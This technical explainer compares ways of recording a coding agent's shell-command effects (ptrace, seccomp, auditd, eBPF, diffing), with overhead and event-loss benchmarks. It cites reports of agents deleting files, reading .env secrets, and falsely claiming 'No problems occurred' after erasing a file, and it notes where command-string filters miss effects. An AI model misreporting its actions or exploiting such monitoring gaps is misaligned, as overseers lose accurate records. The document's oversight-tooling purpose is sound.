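# Overhead, event loss and coverage of the ways to record what a coding agent's shell commands do

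## What should a record of a shell command contain, and how can one be made?

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a program that connects a large language model to tools so that the model can read files, edit them, run tests and carry out programming tasks with little supervision. One of the tools is usually a shell, which runs whatever command line the model writes, often on the user's machine and with the user's privileges. A long session can involve hundreds of commands. Someone who wants to check the work, or undo part of it, needs a record of what each command did to the machine. Operating systems offer several ways to make one, most of them built for debugging, security auditing or backup. These methods differ considerably in what they record and how much they slow the machine down.

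### Command text and tool logs

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove a project's build artifacts and recompile. The agent proposes an ordinary command, `make clean && make`. `make` is a build tool that follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile, and `clean` names one set of those instructions. The same command has different effects in two workspaces. In one, `clean` deletes `build/`, a folder of compiled output that the next build regenerates. In the other, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the repository's history.

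A command often runs code stored elsewhere, and its text stays the same when that code changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing the file system and finds that in 52 of them a filter inspected the command string but missed the command's effect. The paper gives the example of `cargo build`, the usual way to compile a Rust project. If the project depends on a malicious package, that package's build script can read the user's SSH key and alter the shell configuration, even though the command looks routine. Different commands can also have the same effect, so a filter that blocks `rm` still lets an agent delete files with `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`.

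An agent's tool log adds little to the command text. Claude Code can run a user's script before each tool call. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the script receives the command (`npm test`), a short description ("Run test suite"), the working directory and some session details. Codex can print a machine-readable log of its session. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* page lists command executions and file changes as separate kinds of item, and its sample command item contains the command text and a status. A Go client for Codex on pkg.go.dev also has fields for the exit code and the printed output. The output can help because `make` normally prints the commands it runs, so a careful reader might spot the deletion. But a single character in the Makefile stops it printing them, and a compiled program prints only what its author chose to print.

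Claude Code also keeps checkpoints, which are saved copies of files that the user can rewind to. Anthropic's list of limitations says that checkpoints cover changes made through Claude Code's file-editing tools but not files modified by shell commands. The one exception, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, is that rewinding can reverse a change made by `sed -i` (in-place text substitution) if an editing tool had already modified the same file. The agent software can back up a file before an edit call because the call names the file and contains the change, but a shell command doesn't give it this information in advance.

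The agent also can't reliably fill the gap by describing its own work, because it normally gets back only a command's printed output. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 68% of the reports that show how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People file such reports when something breaks, so the percentage is little evidence of how agents behave in ordinary sessions.

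### What the record should hold

A record good enough for both checking and reversing a command would contain:

- every file that the command created, changed, deleted or renamed, with the earlier content of whatever it overwrote or removed;
- every process it started, including the ones that its scripts and build tools started in turn;
- reads of sensitive files, such as SSH keys, credential stores and the `.env` files in which many projects keep passwords;
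- network connections, attempted as well as completed, with their destinations;
- the command and process responsible for each of these effects, which is what attribution means here.

A record of file changes alone would miss one of the clearest cases in the tests by Wu and colleagues. An agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like a dependency check, but the script read `.env` and then repeatedly tried to open network connections. It changed no files, so comparing the workspace before and after shows no difference.

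The record also has to cover changes outside the project folder. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42% involved harm outside the project, to system files, personal files or secrets. Legitimate work often changes things outside the folder too. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that agents install packages, populate databases, modify configuration and start services, and that a git diff (the standard listing of changes in a version-controlled project) shows only the changes to files under version control.

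The list deliberately leaves out ordinary file reads. A program opens shared libraries, language settings and configuration files before it starts its main work, and a compiler opens thousands of header files. According to Wu and colleagues, a typical agent command produces tens of kilobytes of raw trace, most of it from such reads. Recording all of it may still make sense, since nobody knows beforehand which file will matter, but a person reviewing the command needs a selection.

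### Review and undo

Review and undo use different parts of the record. A reviewer needs to know which files changed and how, which programs ran, what they read and where they connected. The order of individual operations is often a distraction. In an example by Zhong and colleagues, a program empties file `x`, writes new text into it, deletes file `y`, and renames `x` to `y`. A log of operations has at least four entries for this, but most reviewers would rather read the net result, which is that `x` is gone and `y` has new content.

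Undoing a write to a file requires the file's old content. A log entry showing that a process emptied `app.js` is enough to raise an alarm, but not to restore the file. The old content must be saved before the write, so a recorder that reacts only afterwards is too late unless an earlier copy exists.

Attribution matters much less for undo. *AgentRewind* (2026), a recovery system for agents, restores a workspace by comparing the current file tree with a saved one. It deletes the paths that the saved tree lacks and writes the rest back from the saved copy. This does not require knowing which process made which change, as long as the user wants to restore the whole workspace. To reverse one command and keep the edits that someone else made in the meantime, the user has to know which changes the command made.

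Some effects cannot be undone. An agent cannot unread a secret, as Zhong and colleagues put it. Nor can a local rollback recall a request that has reached a remote server. A record of such effects is useful only for review. A user who learns from it that a key leaked, for example, can replace the key. Running programs are an intermediate case. Restoring files neither stops a service that the command started nor restarts one that it killed, so *Returning to Development States* distinguishes a checkpoint of the files on disk from a snapshot of the live machine.

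### System calls and process trees

Most ways of recording a command depend on the boundary between the kernel and user space. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to the disk, memory and network hardware. Shells, compilers and nearly all other programs run in user space and cannot access that hardware directly. To open a file, start a process or connect to a server, a program makes a system call. It puts a number for the operation and its arguments into the processor's registers, then transfers control to the kernel. The kernel checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns a result.

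*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) counts 407 system calls in Linux 6.14. A record of effects needs only some of them. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) logs 80, chosen to cover reading and writing data, creating processes, changing privileges and altering file names or permissions. The many ways to write a deletion lead to only a few system calls. For example, `rm` and Python's `os.remove` both end in a call from the `unlink` family.

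A system call is only a request, and Houssel and colleagues stress that an operation recorded on its way into the kernel may still fail a permission check, so a recorder has to capture the outcome as well as the arguments. The record should also include refused attempts, labelled separately, because an attempt to read a private key is informative even if it fails.

Attributing an action to the agent depends on the process tree. On Linux, a program typically starts another in two steps. The call `fork`, or its relative `clone`, duplicates the running process, and `execve` then loads a new program into the copy. Every process therefore has a parent. For `make clean`, the agent's shell starts `make`, and `make` starts `rm`, either directly or through another shell. `rm` deletes `src/`, but its deletion calls contain no reference to the agent. A recorder that has followed every `fork` and `execve`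 can trace `rm` back to the agent. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a tree for coding agents and also uses it inside the kernel to discard events from unrelated programs on the same machine.

### Five mechanisms

ptrace is a Linux system call made for debuggers. It lets one process observe and control another and inspect its memory and registers, according to Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*. The recorder sits in user space, and the kernel stops the recorded program at its system calls so that the recorder can look. The best-known tool built on it, `strace`, outputs a line of text per call, with the arguments and the result.

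The Linux Audit subsystem records events from inside the kernel. An administrator loads rules that select system calls or files, and the kernel produces a record for each match. A background program, auditd, writes the records to a system-wide log on disk. According to SUSE's documentation, the log links processes to the user who started them.

eBPF lets a privileged user load small programs into a running Linux kernel and attach them to hooks, the points at which the kernel will run them. A hook can be the entry or exit of a system call, an internal kernel function, or a security check in the Linux Security Modules framework (an LSM hook). Before loading a program, the kernel verifies that it terminates and stays within its own memory. There is no fixed output. Each program collects the fields its author chose and passes them to a collector in user space, so two eBPF recorders can produce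 quite different logs of the same build.

File-event interfaces are operating system services that observe the file system and report changes to files: inotify and fanotify on Linux, FSEvents on macOS and the USN journal on Windows. A program names the files, folders or volumes to watch and gets a stream of notices, each with the kind of change and a way to identify the affected file or folder.

In state diffing, a program records the state of the files before a command runs, checks them again afterwards, and lists the paths that appeared, disappeared or changed, with the old and new content if it kept a copy. It observes nothing while the command runs. Git does this for the files in a project, and snapshots of a whole file system extend it to everything on the disk.

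### Measures

Published comparisons use "overhead" for several quantities. One is wall-clock overhead, the percentage by which recording lengthens a command's running time. If a build takes 100 seconds alone and 120 seconds under a recorder, its wall-clock overhead is 20%. If it takes 500 seconds under the recorder, the overhead is 400%.

Collector CPU overhead is the recorder's processor time as a percentage of the workload's, the definition Sekar and colleagues use. They chose processor time because they had inserted pauses into their benchmarks, and a pause lengthens the running time without using the processor. On a machine with idle cores, this overhead can be high while the build hardly slows, because the recorder works in parallel. Houssel and colleagues measure the increase in processor time between an unrecorded workload and a recorded one, so the percentages in the two papers are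 not directly comparable.

Event loss is the share of events that the recorder should have captured and did not:

event loss = (1 − recorded events / expected events) × 100%

The expected number of events has to come from outside the recorder. Houssel and colleagues run `echo` 50,000 times, which creates 50,000 processes. If the log contains 2,500 of those process creations, the loss is 1 − 2,500/50,000, or 95%. Sekar and colleagues picked simple benchmarks because nobody knows in advance how many system calls a large compilation will make. A loss figure holds only for the kind of event counted, and the recorder may lose a larger or smaller share of other kinds in the same run.

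Coverage, which has no formula, is the range of effects that a mechanism can record when it drops no events. For example, a file-event interface that delivers every notice has zero event loss but still doesn't report network connections. Gaps in coverage exist even on an idle machine, while event loss tends to appear under load.

Overhead and loss have to be read together, because a recorder spends almost no processor time on an event it drops. Suppose that a recorder spends 20 microseconds of processor time on each event and that a workload with 10 seconds of processor time produces 50,000 events. Recording them all takes one second, a collector CPU overhead of 10%. If the recorder drops 95% of them and dropping takes no time, its overhead falls to 0.5%. Sekar and colleagues roughly reproduced the published overhead of CamFlow, a research recorder, on an unmodified benchmark while it was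 dropping most of the events. They therefore slowed the benchmarks down until loss fell below 10%, and only then measured overhead. A recorder can also avoid loss by making the recorded program wait whenever the recorder falls behind (backpressure), but this adds wall-clock overhead.

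## How much does watching each system call slow a command down?

A recorder that watches system calls delays each one slightly, so the total slowdown grows with the number of calls a command makes. *SysComb* (2026), which describes a tool for restricting a program's system calls, compares the delay for two methods. A call took about 12 microseconds longer when a separate process inspected it through ptrace, and about 0.13 microseconds longer when an eBPF program recorded it inside the kernel. Most of this ninety-fold difference comes from switching between the command and the inspecting process.

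### The two stops of ptrace

Suppose that `rm` deletes `notes.txt` while `strace` is recording it. The deletion then takes five steps:

1. `rm` makes the system call `unlinkat`. Before doing any of the work, the kernel stops `rm` (the syscall-entry-stop) and wakes `strace`.
2. The processor makes a context switch, in which the kernel saves the state of `rm` and loads that of `strace`.
3. `strace` reads the registers. They contain the address of the file name in `rm`'s memory, not the name itself, so `strace` needs a further request to the kernel to fetch the name.
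4. `strace` issues the ptrace request `PTRACE_SYSCALL`, which resumes `rm` until the next entry or exit. The processor switches back, and the kernel deletes the file.
5. The kernel stops `rm` again before returning to its code (the syscall-exit-stop). After another switch, `strace` reads the result, finishes its line of output and resumes `rm`.

Each stop takes two context switches, according to *strace --seccomp-bpf*, a talk by `strace` contributor Chaignon (2020). Each recorded call stops the command twice, so it takes four switches.

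*SysComb* timed `getpid`, which returns the process's ID and requires almost no work from the kernel. Over a million repetitions on a Threadripper 2950X with Linux 6.8, the call averaged 166 nanoseconds untraced and 11,931 under ptrace. `getpid` has no arguments, so the ptrace figure doesn't include fetching a file name, and a file operation under `strace` should take longer. *Software Performance Analysis* put the overhead at several microseconds per call in 2005, which suggests that two decades of faster processors have reduced it little.

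The stops are also useful. While the kernel holds `rm` at the entry stop, `notes.txt` still exists, so a recorder can copy the content that an undo would need. The recorder can also inspect the program's whole memory, which is why *Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows* (2024) describes ptrace as the most detailed of the methods it discusses. Because the command waits at each stop, a slow tracer delays the command but doesn't lose events.

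### Letting uninteresting calls run

By default, `strace` stops the program at every system call, including those the user has asked it not to print. Chaignon showed this by compiling the Linux kernel under `strace` and printing only `connect` calls, which a build rarely makes. The build's wall-clock time doubled, from 12 minutes 27 seconds without `strace` to 24 minutes 54 seconds with it. Nearly all of the added time was spent on stops for calls that `strace` then discarded.

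`strace` can avoid unnecessary stops by using seccomp, a sandboxing facility in Linux. A process can install a seccomp filter, a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each system call and whose return value determines what happens next. *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* (Chaignon, 2019) explains that the `--seccomp-bpf` option installs a filter that returns one of two values. For a call that the user wants to see, the filter returns a value that makes the kernel stop the program and notify the tracer. For any other call, it returns "allow", and the kernel carries out the call without stopping the program.

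`strace` also has to resume the program differently. After the entry stop of an interesting call, it still uses `PTRACE_SYSCALL` to stop the program again at exit and read the result, because the filter runs only at entry. After the exit stop, it uses `PTRACE_CONT`, which lets the program run until the filter next triggers a stop. An interesting call therefore still causes two stops, and an uninteresting one causes none. On kernels older than 4.8, an interesting call causes three, because the filter's stop comes before the ordinary entry stop.

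Running a filter adds little time to each call. In the *SysComb* test, `getpid` took 217 nanoseconds with a filter in place, 51 more than without one. With the option, Chaignon's kernel build ran about twice as fast as under ordinary `strace` and only slightly slower than with no recorder. But tracing only `connect` is an easy case, because a full record of a command's effects covers many more kinds of call and the tracer has to stop far more often.

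A seccomp filter can examine a call's number and its plain numeric arguments, but it can't follow an address into the program's memory, where the file's path is stored. It therefore can't tell `.env` from a header file. Skipping every `openat` call whose flags request only read access would avoid thousands of stops when a compiler runs, but the record would no longer show that the script from the previous section read `.env`. Skipping `read` and `write` does less harm, because the `openat` call already shows which file the program opened and whether it could write to it.

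Chaignon notes two limitations of the option, which are that it always traces child processes and can't attach to a process that is already running. Neither is a problem for a recorder that launches the agent's shell itself and is meant to follow everything the shell starts. The filter itself could cause trouble, because *Zero-consistency root emulation for unprivileged container image build* (2024) describes an installed filter as permanent and binding on all descendants. If an agent's command leaves a development server running and the recorder then exits, the server keeps the filter but has no tracer, and its filtered calls fail with `ENOSYS` ("function not implemented"). The recorder therefore has to keep running until the last descendant has finished.

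Since Linux 5.0, a filter can also pass a call to another process through a file descriptor, without ptrace. In *SysComb*, `getpid` took 5,167 nanoseconds this way, less than half the ptrace figure but about 17 times the eBPF figure.

### Measured slowdowns on builds and file-heavy commands

In *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024) ran the same workloads under five recorders. Their machine had an Intel i7-1165G7, 16 GiB of memory, an NVMe SSD and Linux 6.1. They confined each workload to one core and averaged three runs. The table gives the percentage wall-clock overhead for four of the recorders.

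| Workload | strace | CARE | ReproZip | fsatrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling with gcc | 206 | 136 | 344 | 4 |
| Compiling packages with Spack | 111 | 119 | 359 | −1 |
| Version-control checkout | 160 | 71 | 428 | 5 |
| Unpacking tar archives | 114 | 44 | 149 | 4 |
| Copying files with `cp` | 380 | 641 | 5,791 | 37 |
| Postmark (many small files) | 650 | 231 | 1,733 | 2 |
| SPLASH-3 (mostly computation) | 16 | 9 | 75 | 5 |
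| BLAST (searching gene sequences) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

`strace`, CARE and ReproZip all use ptrace. A compile that normally takes one minute takes about three under `strace`, while a BLAST search, which mostly computes, takes barely longer. CARE and ReproZip also save copies of the files a program uses, so that someone else can repeat the run. Their results are the best available hint of how much keeping old content for undo would slow a command. ReproZip made `cp` take about 59 times as long. But the gcc compile finished sooner under CARE than under `strace`, even though CARE saved copies, so copying need not be the largest source of overhead.

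Grayson and colleagues set `strace` to leave out `read`, `write`, `send` and `recv`, but their description of the configuration doesn't mention the seccomp option. Without that option, `strace` would still have stopped at those calls, so a recorder that filters them with seccomp might be noticeably faster. fsatrace appeared to speed up one workload, a web client, by 23%, so differences of a few percent mean little. The tests ran on a single core, so they don't show how much a tracer slows a parallel build. Even with these limits, Grayson and colleagues concluded that the ptrace-based recorders were too slow to leave on all the time.

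fsatrace avoids the switching altogether. It replaces the standard library's file functions with versions that log each request and then call the real function, so the logging happens inside the recorded process. *SysComb* measured 200 nanoseconds for `getpid` with this technique. The low cost comes with a thin record. fsatrace logs file operations but not the starting of processes, and a program that makes its system calls without the standard library escapes it.

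*LaForge* (2021), a build tool, combines the two methods. It watches the files its commands read and write, so that a later build can rerun only the commands whose inputs have changed. It uses ptrace with a seccomp filter, and injects a small library to handle a few frequent calls. The library reports each of these calls through shared memory, then makes the call from an address that the filter exempts, so the command isn't stopped. Using the library reduced the tracing overhead by at least 10%. The paper describes the remaining overhead as small, because build tools spend most of their time in their own code. The gcc result above shows that this can't be assumed for every compile under every tracer.

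### Four kinds of eBPF program

An eBPF program runs in the middle of the system call it records, on the same processor. It copies a few fields into a buffer, and the call continues without waiting for the collector to read them. The call is delayed only by the time it takes to enter the eBPF program and run it, which depends on the kind of eBPF program.

Tracepoint programs attach to places that kernel developers have marked in the source code, including the entry and exit of system calls. A tracepoint adds almost no overhead until someone attaches a program to it. Houssel and colleagues explain that an active tracepoint calls a general dispatcher, which copies a fixed set of arguments into a record and passes it to each attached program.

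Kprobe programs can attach to nearly any function in the kernel. *Survey and analysis of kernel and userspace tracers on Linux* (Gebai and Dagenais, 2018) describes the original method. The kernel saves the instruction at the chosen place and writes a breakpoint over it. The breakpoint interrupts the processor, and a handler saves the registers and runs the probe. The processor then executes the saved instruction and continues. Newer kernels replace the breakpoint with a faster jump where the surrounding instructions allow it.

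Fentry and fexit programs run at the start and end of a kernel function. The compiler leaves an instruction that does nothing at the start of each function, and the kernel replaces it with a call to a trampoline, a short piece of machine code that the kernel generates for that function and program. The trampoline passes the function's arguments directly to the program, without an interrupt or a general dispatcher.

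LSM programs also use a trampoline, but they attach to the kernel's security checks. The kernel runs these checks partway through an operation, after it has copied the arguments into its own memory.

### The cost of recording the outcome

Houssel and colleagues compared the four kinds on a 24-core host running Debian 12 and Linux 6.1. They used three workloads of 50,000 operations each: opening web connections, writing 512 KB files and running `echo`. They averaged ten runs after ten warm-up runs. Unlike the `strace` figures, their percentages are increases in processor time. Their eBPF programs all collected the same fields and shared the same logger, so the differences between them come from how they attach.

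| Hook | Connections | File creation | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *System call, entry only* | | | |
| fentry | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| tracepoint | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| kprobe | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| *Security check, with outcome* | | | |
| LSM | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| fentry/fexit | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| kprobe and return probe | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |

At the system call, the overhead of the different kinds of program varies by less than one percentage point. Recording the result as well as the arguments makes a larger difference. A program that runs at the start of a function can record only the arguments, so a second program has to run when the function returns, and the recorder has to combine the data from both. For file creation at the security check, this raised the overhead of fentry from 7.01% to 10.01% and that of kprobe from 8.99% to 12.99%.

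An LSM program needs to run only once per operation. The kernel calls its security modules in order and stops when one refuses the operation. Houssel and colleagues registered their program last, so it ran only if every other module had allowed the operation. The program could therefore get both the verdict and the arguments in the same run.

This shortcut has two drawbacks for recording an agent's commands. The program never runs for an operation that an earlier module refused, so the record lacks the failed attempts that a reviewer would want to see. An operation can also pass the security check and still fail, for example because the disk is full. A recorder that needs every result would still have to add exit hooks, which add overhead.

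File creation takes the most time under every kind of program, partly because its arguments take longer to parse and the kernel does more work to set up a new file. Overhead also depends on the choice of hook. The Postmark workload reopens each file to read it, so a hook on the open calls runs 100,000 times to find 50,000 creations, or 200,000 times with exit hooks. Houssel and colleagues hooked a security check that occurs only when the kernel creates a file, so a hook there runs 50,000 times.

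Each of these programs recorded one kind of event. A recorder that covers 80 system calls runs its hooks far more often, so these percentages are a lower limit for a complete tool. The server tests in *SysComb* give an idea of how much hooking every call slows a program. Its eBPF program ran at the entry of each system call and recorded only the call's number. The 90th-percentile response times of nine server programs rose by 1.5% (PostgreSQL) to about 10% (Lighttpd). Servers make system calls at a high rate, so a compile would probably slow down less.

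### Ignoring the rest of the machine

An eBPF hook normally runs for every process on the computer, including the user's browser. A recorder meant only for the agent can exclude other processes at three points. It can attach its eBPF program to a cgroup, a group of processes that the kernel manages together, so that the program doesn't run for processes outside it. It can check the cgroup inside the program, much as AgentSight checks its process tree. Or it can record everything and filter the events later in user space.

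Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers side by side and recorded one of them. On the process workload, an LSM program attached to that container's cgroup added 0.45% overhead. Filtering inside the program instead added 0.85%, and filtering afterwards added 1.66% and doubled the volume of the log. Only LSM programs, among the four kinds, can be attached to a cgroup. Attached this way, they also added less overhead than fentry programs that filtered internally (0.57%).

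For file creation, the three LSM figures were 7.89%, 8.55% and 9.55%. Filtering removed a smaller share of the overhead here, because most of it came from events the recorder was meant to capture. Filtering would help less with an agent on an otherwise quiet laptop than in these tests, where the second container was as busy as the first. Container software already gives each container its own cgroup, so an agent that works in a container needs no extra setup.

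### Number of calls times cost per call

A simple model accounts for much of the variation between workloads:

added time = number of calls × cost per call

The delay per call depends mainly on the recorder, and the number of calls depends on the command. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) reports that CamFlow, which records inside the kernel, added negligible overhead to a kernel build and up to 15% to Postmark. The paper attributes the difference to the number of system calls per unit of time. These percentages may be unreliable because Sekar and colleagues later found that CamFlow dropped most events under load.

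As an example, take two commands. All the figures for the commands are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic:

- A compile that mostly computes takes 100 seconds alone and makes 500,000 system calls, of which 100,000 interest the recorder.
- A package install that mostly writes small files takes 20 seconds alone and makes 1,000,000 calls, of which 500,000 interest the recorder.

The added times per call come from the `getpid` test in *SysComb*, after subtracting the 166 nanoseconds that the call takes anyway. They are 11,765 nanoseconds for ptrace, 51 for a seccomp filter and 131 for an eBPF program at the entry of the call. For the compile under plain ptrace, the model gives 500,000 × 11,765 ns = 5.9 seconds. With a filter, ptrace adds 11,765 ns to each of 100,000 calls and the filter adds 51 ns to each of the 500,000, for a total of 1.2 seconds.

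| Recorder | Added to the compile | Added to the install |
|---|---|---|
| ptrace at every call | 5.9 s (5.9%) | 11.8 s (59%) |
| ptrace with a seccomp filter | 1.2 s (1.2%) | 5.9 s (30%) |
| eBPF at every entry | 0.07 s (0.07%) | 0.13 s (0.7%) |

Under plain ptrace, the install has ten times the percentage overhead of the compile because it makes 50,000 calls per second and the compile makes 5,000. This ratio doesn't depend on how much time the recorder adds to each call, as long as it adds the same amount for both commands. The filter reduces the compile's overhead by a larger proportion because a larger share of the compile's calls are uninteresting.

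The absolute figures are too low. The measured overhead for compiling with gcc was 206%, and at 11,765 nanoseconds per call, the compile would have needed about 175,000 calls per second of its normal running time to reach that. It probably did make more than the 5,000 per second assumed here, because a compiler that starts afresh for every small source file spends much of its time loading libraries and opening headers. `strace` also does work that the `getpid` test leaves out, such as fetching file names and writing its log. In addition, ptrace reports signals, including the one a parent process receives whenever a child ends, which happens often in a build. The eBPF row is too low for a similar reason, because the program in *SysComb* saved neither arguments nor results.

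Grayson and colleagues warn against treating the relation as strictly linear. Their benchmarks fell into more distinct groups than expected from a linear formula, and a workload whose system calls were a mix of two other workloads' calls didn't necessarily have the corresponding mix of their running times.

Parallel builds complicate the model further. eBPF programs run on whichever processor makes the call, so the delays of eight compile jobs on eight cores can overlap. A single ptrace tracer handles stops one at a time. *LaForge* works this way, so its commands run in parallel between calls but wait their turn at each one. If the tracer itself spent the full 11,765 nanoseconds on each call, it could handle at most about 85,000 calls per second for the whole build, however many cores the build used.

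## Which tracers keep up with a heavy build?

Processes in a parallel build have to queue for a single ptrace tracer. An eBPF recorder avoids that queue, but its collector still has to read and store every event and can fall behind. Two research groups have run several complete recorders on the same workloads. Sekar and colleagues did so in 2024 while developing eAudit, so they had a stake in one of the tools. Houssel and colleagues, who built none of the tools they tested, published their comparison in 2026. eAudit did best in both comparisons, but the two groups got nearly opposite results for Linux Audit.

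Tracee, Tetragon and sysdig are made for troubleshooting and security monitoring, and can log system calls. CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE are research systems that build a provenance graph, which links each process to the files, connections and other processes it affected. SPADE gets its events from auditd. eAudit only writes a compact log of system calls, so any graph has to be built afterwards.

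### The fastest rate without loss

Sekar and colleagues began with two single-threaded workloads on a two-core machine (an Intel i7-6500U with 8 GB of memory). Postmark imitates a mail server that handles many small files, and shbm is a shell script that repeatedly starts `/bin/echo`. auditd and sysdig ran directly on Ubuntu 22.04. CamFlow and ProvBPF need particular Fedora kernels, so they ran in a virtual machine on the same computer. The researchers tried every setting that affected performance and kept the fastest one that still recorded every process.

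At full speed, CamFlow lost about 66% of Postmark's file creations and deletions, and ProvBPF lost about 98%. The researchers then added longer and longer pauses to the benchmark to find a rate each tool could sustain. If a tool captures everything once the benchmark takes three times as long, it can handle about a third of the original event rate.

sysdig needed about a threefold slowdown. CamFlow's collector process kept a processor core fully busy, and dropped records, until the slowdown reached eightfold on shbm and sixteenfold on Postmark. ProvBPF needed roughly a hundredfold slowdown before it captured a significant share of the events. These slowdowns came from the inserted pauses. Someone who ran sysdig on the original benchmark would have had a faster run, with gaps in the log.

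auditd needed no pauses. It lost nothing, but shbm took about 5 times as long as usual and Postmark about 8 times. The processor times suggest why. For every second of processor time that Postmark used, auditd and its kernel thread used 6.5 seconds, and for shbm they used 3.6. If benchmark and collector had simply taken turns, the runs would have taken about 7.5 and 4.6 times as long, close to the observed slowdowns. This fits the explanation that Sekar and colleagues offer, which is that auditd holds a program back until it has caught up.

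### A kernel compile on twelve cores

The main tests ran on a newer machine with twelve cores (an i7-12700 with 16 GB of memory) and Linux 5.19 or 6.2. Sekar and colleagues added five workloads:

- a compile of the Linux kernel;
- httperf, a load test for web servers;
- `find`, listing every file name under `/usr`;
- `tar`, packing `/usr/lib` into an archive;
- rdwr, a C program that reads and writes in a tight loop.

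The kernel compile can use all the cores by itself. For the other workloads, the researchers ran up to twelve copies at once. They also switched sysdig from text to its faster binary log format, and ran it as a kernel module because they found the eBPF version slower.

sysdig recorded nearly all of the kernel compile. On the other workloads it dropped most events once several cores were busy, and over 95% in the worst case. The researchers tried Tracee and Tetragon only on the compile, httperf, Postmark and shbm. Both tools lost a significant share of the compile's events, and on Postmark they lost about 90%, compared with about 60% for sysdig.

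eAudit lost nothing on any of the seven workloads. The most demanding was rdwr, which made about 17 million calls per second across the twelve cores, some 200 times the ceiling estimated above for a single ptrace tracer.

The kernel compile made about 27 million system calls, not far below the 32 million in the Postmark run, but it was easier for sysdig because a compiler does a lot of computation between calls. A tool can therefore cope with a long build and still fail on a much shorter command that makes its calls in quick succession.

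The following table gives collector CPU overhead in percent. The researchers slowed the benchmarks on the two-core machine until event loss fell below 10%, but ran them at full speed on the twelve-core machine.

| Tool | Postmark, two-core | shbm, two-core | Postmark, twelve-core | shbm, twelve-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | – | – | 4 | 5 |
| sysdig | 165 | 131 | 65 | 57 |
| CamFlow | 362 | 583 | 50 | 39 |
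| Tracee | – | – | 270 | 184 |
| auditd | 654 | 359 | 900 | 118 |
| Tetragon | – | – | 694 | 615 |

The twelve-core figures make any tool that was dropping events look better than it is, as Sekar and colleagues point out about CamFlow. Switching to a binary format probably also helped sysdig. Tetragon's overhead is high even though it dropped events. It tends to repeat information in every record, including the command line, the user IDs and details of the parent process. An agent's user needs some of this for attribution, but storing it once per process would be enough.

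eAudit's wall-clock overhead was larger than its collector CPU overhead. Over all workloads and numbers of cores, it lengthened the running time by about 18% on average, while its collector used 3.1% of the workload's processor time. `find`, `tar` and rdwr account for much of the 18%, because the researchers chose them to push the call rate to the limit. Without those three, the average was 5.8%.

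The kernel compile produced 605 MB of log with eAudit (178 MB compressed) and about 5 GB with sysdig (619 MB compressed). An agent that rebuilds a large project many times a day would still produce gigabytes of compressed log.

Even a tool that loses no events may still have some in memory when the command ends, leaving its log incomplete. Sekar and colleagues estimated that sysdig takes at least 35 milliseconds to write out this backlog on single-core workloads and 188 milliseconds on twelve-core ones. They estimated about one millisecond for eAudit. Software that shows the user a command's effects should wait until the backlog is written, or it may omit the last few deletions.

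### An independent test

Houssel and colleagues ran five open-source provenance recorders on the same connection, file and process workloads as in their hook tests. Some require a modified kernel, so they ran each recorder in its own Fedora 35 virtual machine. They kept the default settings.

| Tool | Event loss | Overhead in processor time |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | none in any workload | 5.9% (connections), 12% (files) |
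| CamFlow | none for processes, 95–96% for the others | 55% (connections), 45% (files) |
| SPADE | 91–99% | 13.4% (processes) |
| ConProv | over 97% | – |

ProvBPF also lost a large share of its events. eAudit's result is more impressive because it covered the most kinds of call, while ConProv attached to only 9 places in the kernel and still lost nearly all its events. The overhead figures aren't directly comparable with those of the 2024 study, but the independent test confirms that eAudit can record everything at a moderate overhead on a machine its developers didn't choose.

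CamFlow's perfect score on processes is surprising, because Sekar and colleagues had to slow a similar script eightfold before CamFlow's collector could keep up. Their virtual machine ran on a two-core laptop processor, so faster hardware may explain part of the difference. They also counted how often a new program was loaded with `execve`, whereas Houssel and colleagues counted the creation of processes.

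In an appendix, Houssel and colleagues tested sysdig, Tracee, Tetragon and LTTng, a Linux tracer that uses a kernel module. These tools monitored a wide range of system calls and produced large logs with considerable event loss. They weren't compared directly with the provenance recorders, because people mostly use such tools for limited periods and can therefore trace more. Still, nothing in the appendix suggests that newer releases have solved the problem the 2024 study found.

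Recording fewer kinds of call might reduce losses, but the evidence is thin. Sekar and colleagues ran Tetragon on Postmark twice, once recording most of the relevant calls and once recording every call, and the losses were essentially the same. The test couldn't show much because 98% of Postmark's calls were of the relevant kinds. Testing a compile without recording reads and writes would be more informative for an agent.

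eAudit's good results may also depend on how little it does with each event. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, reused its stress benchmarks to test Nitro, their own eBPF recorder, which adds cryptographic tags so that an auditor can detect later changes to the log. Nitro lost almost nothing, while the other logging systems in their test lost between 31% and 98%. When they built their tagging code into eAudit, the combination performed poorly and lost a significant amount of data. The authors had a rival tool to promote, but the result is plausible, since any extra work takes time that the recorder needs for the next event. A developer who extended eAudit to save old file contents or compute checksums would have to measure its losses again.

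### Does auditd lose nothing or nearly everything?

In the 2024 study, auditd lost no events and made programs take five to eight times as long. In the 2026 study, SPADE, which depends on auditd, lost 91–99% of events and added only 13.4% to the processor time of the process workload. The tests differed enough that both results can be right.

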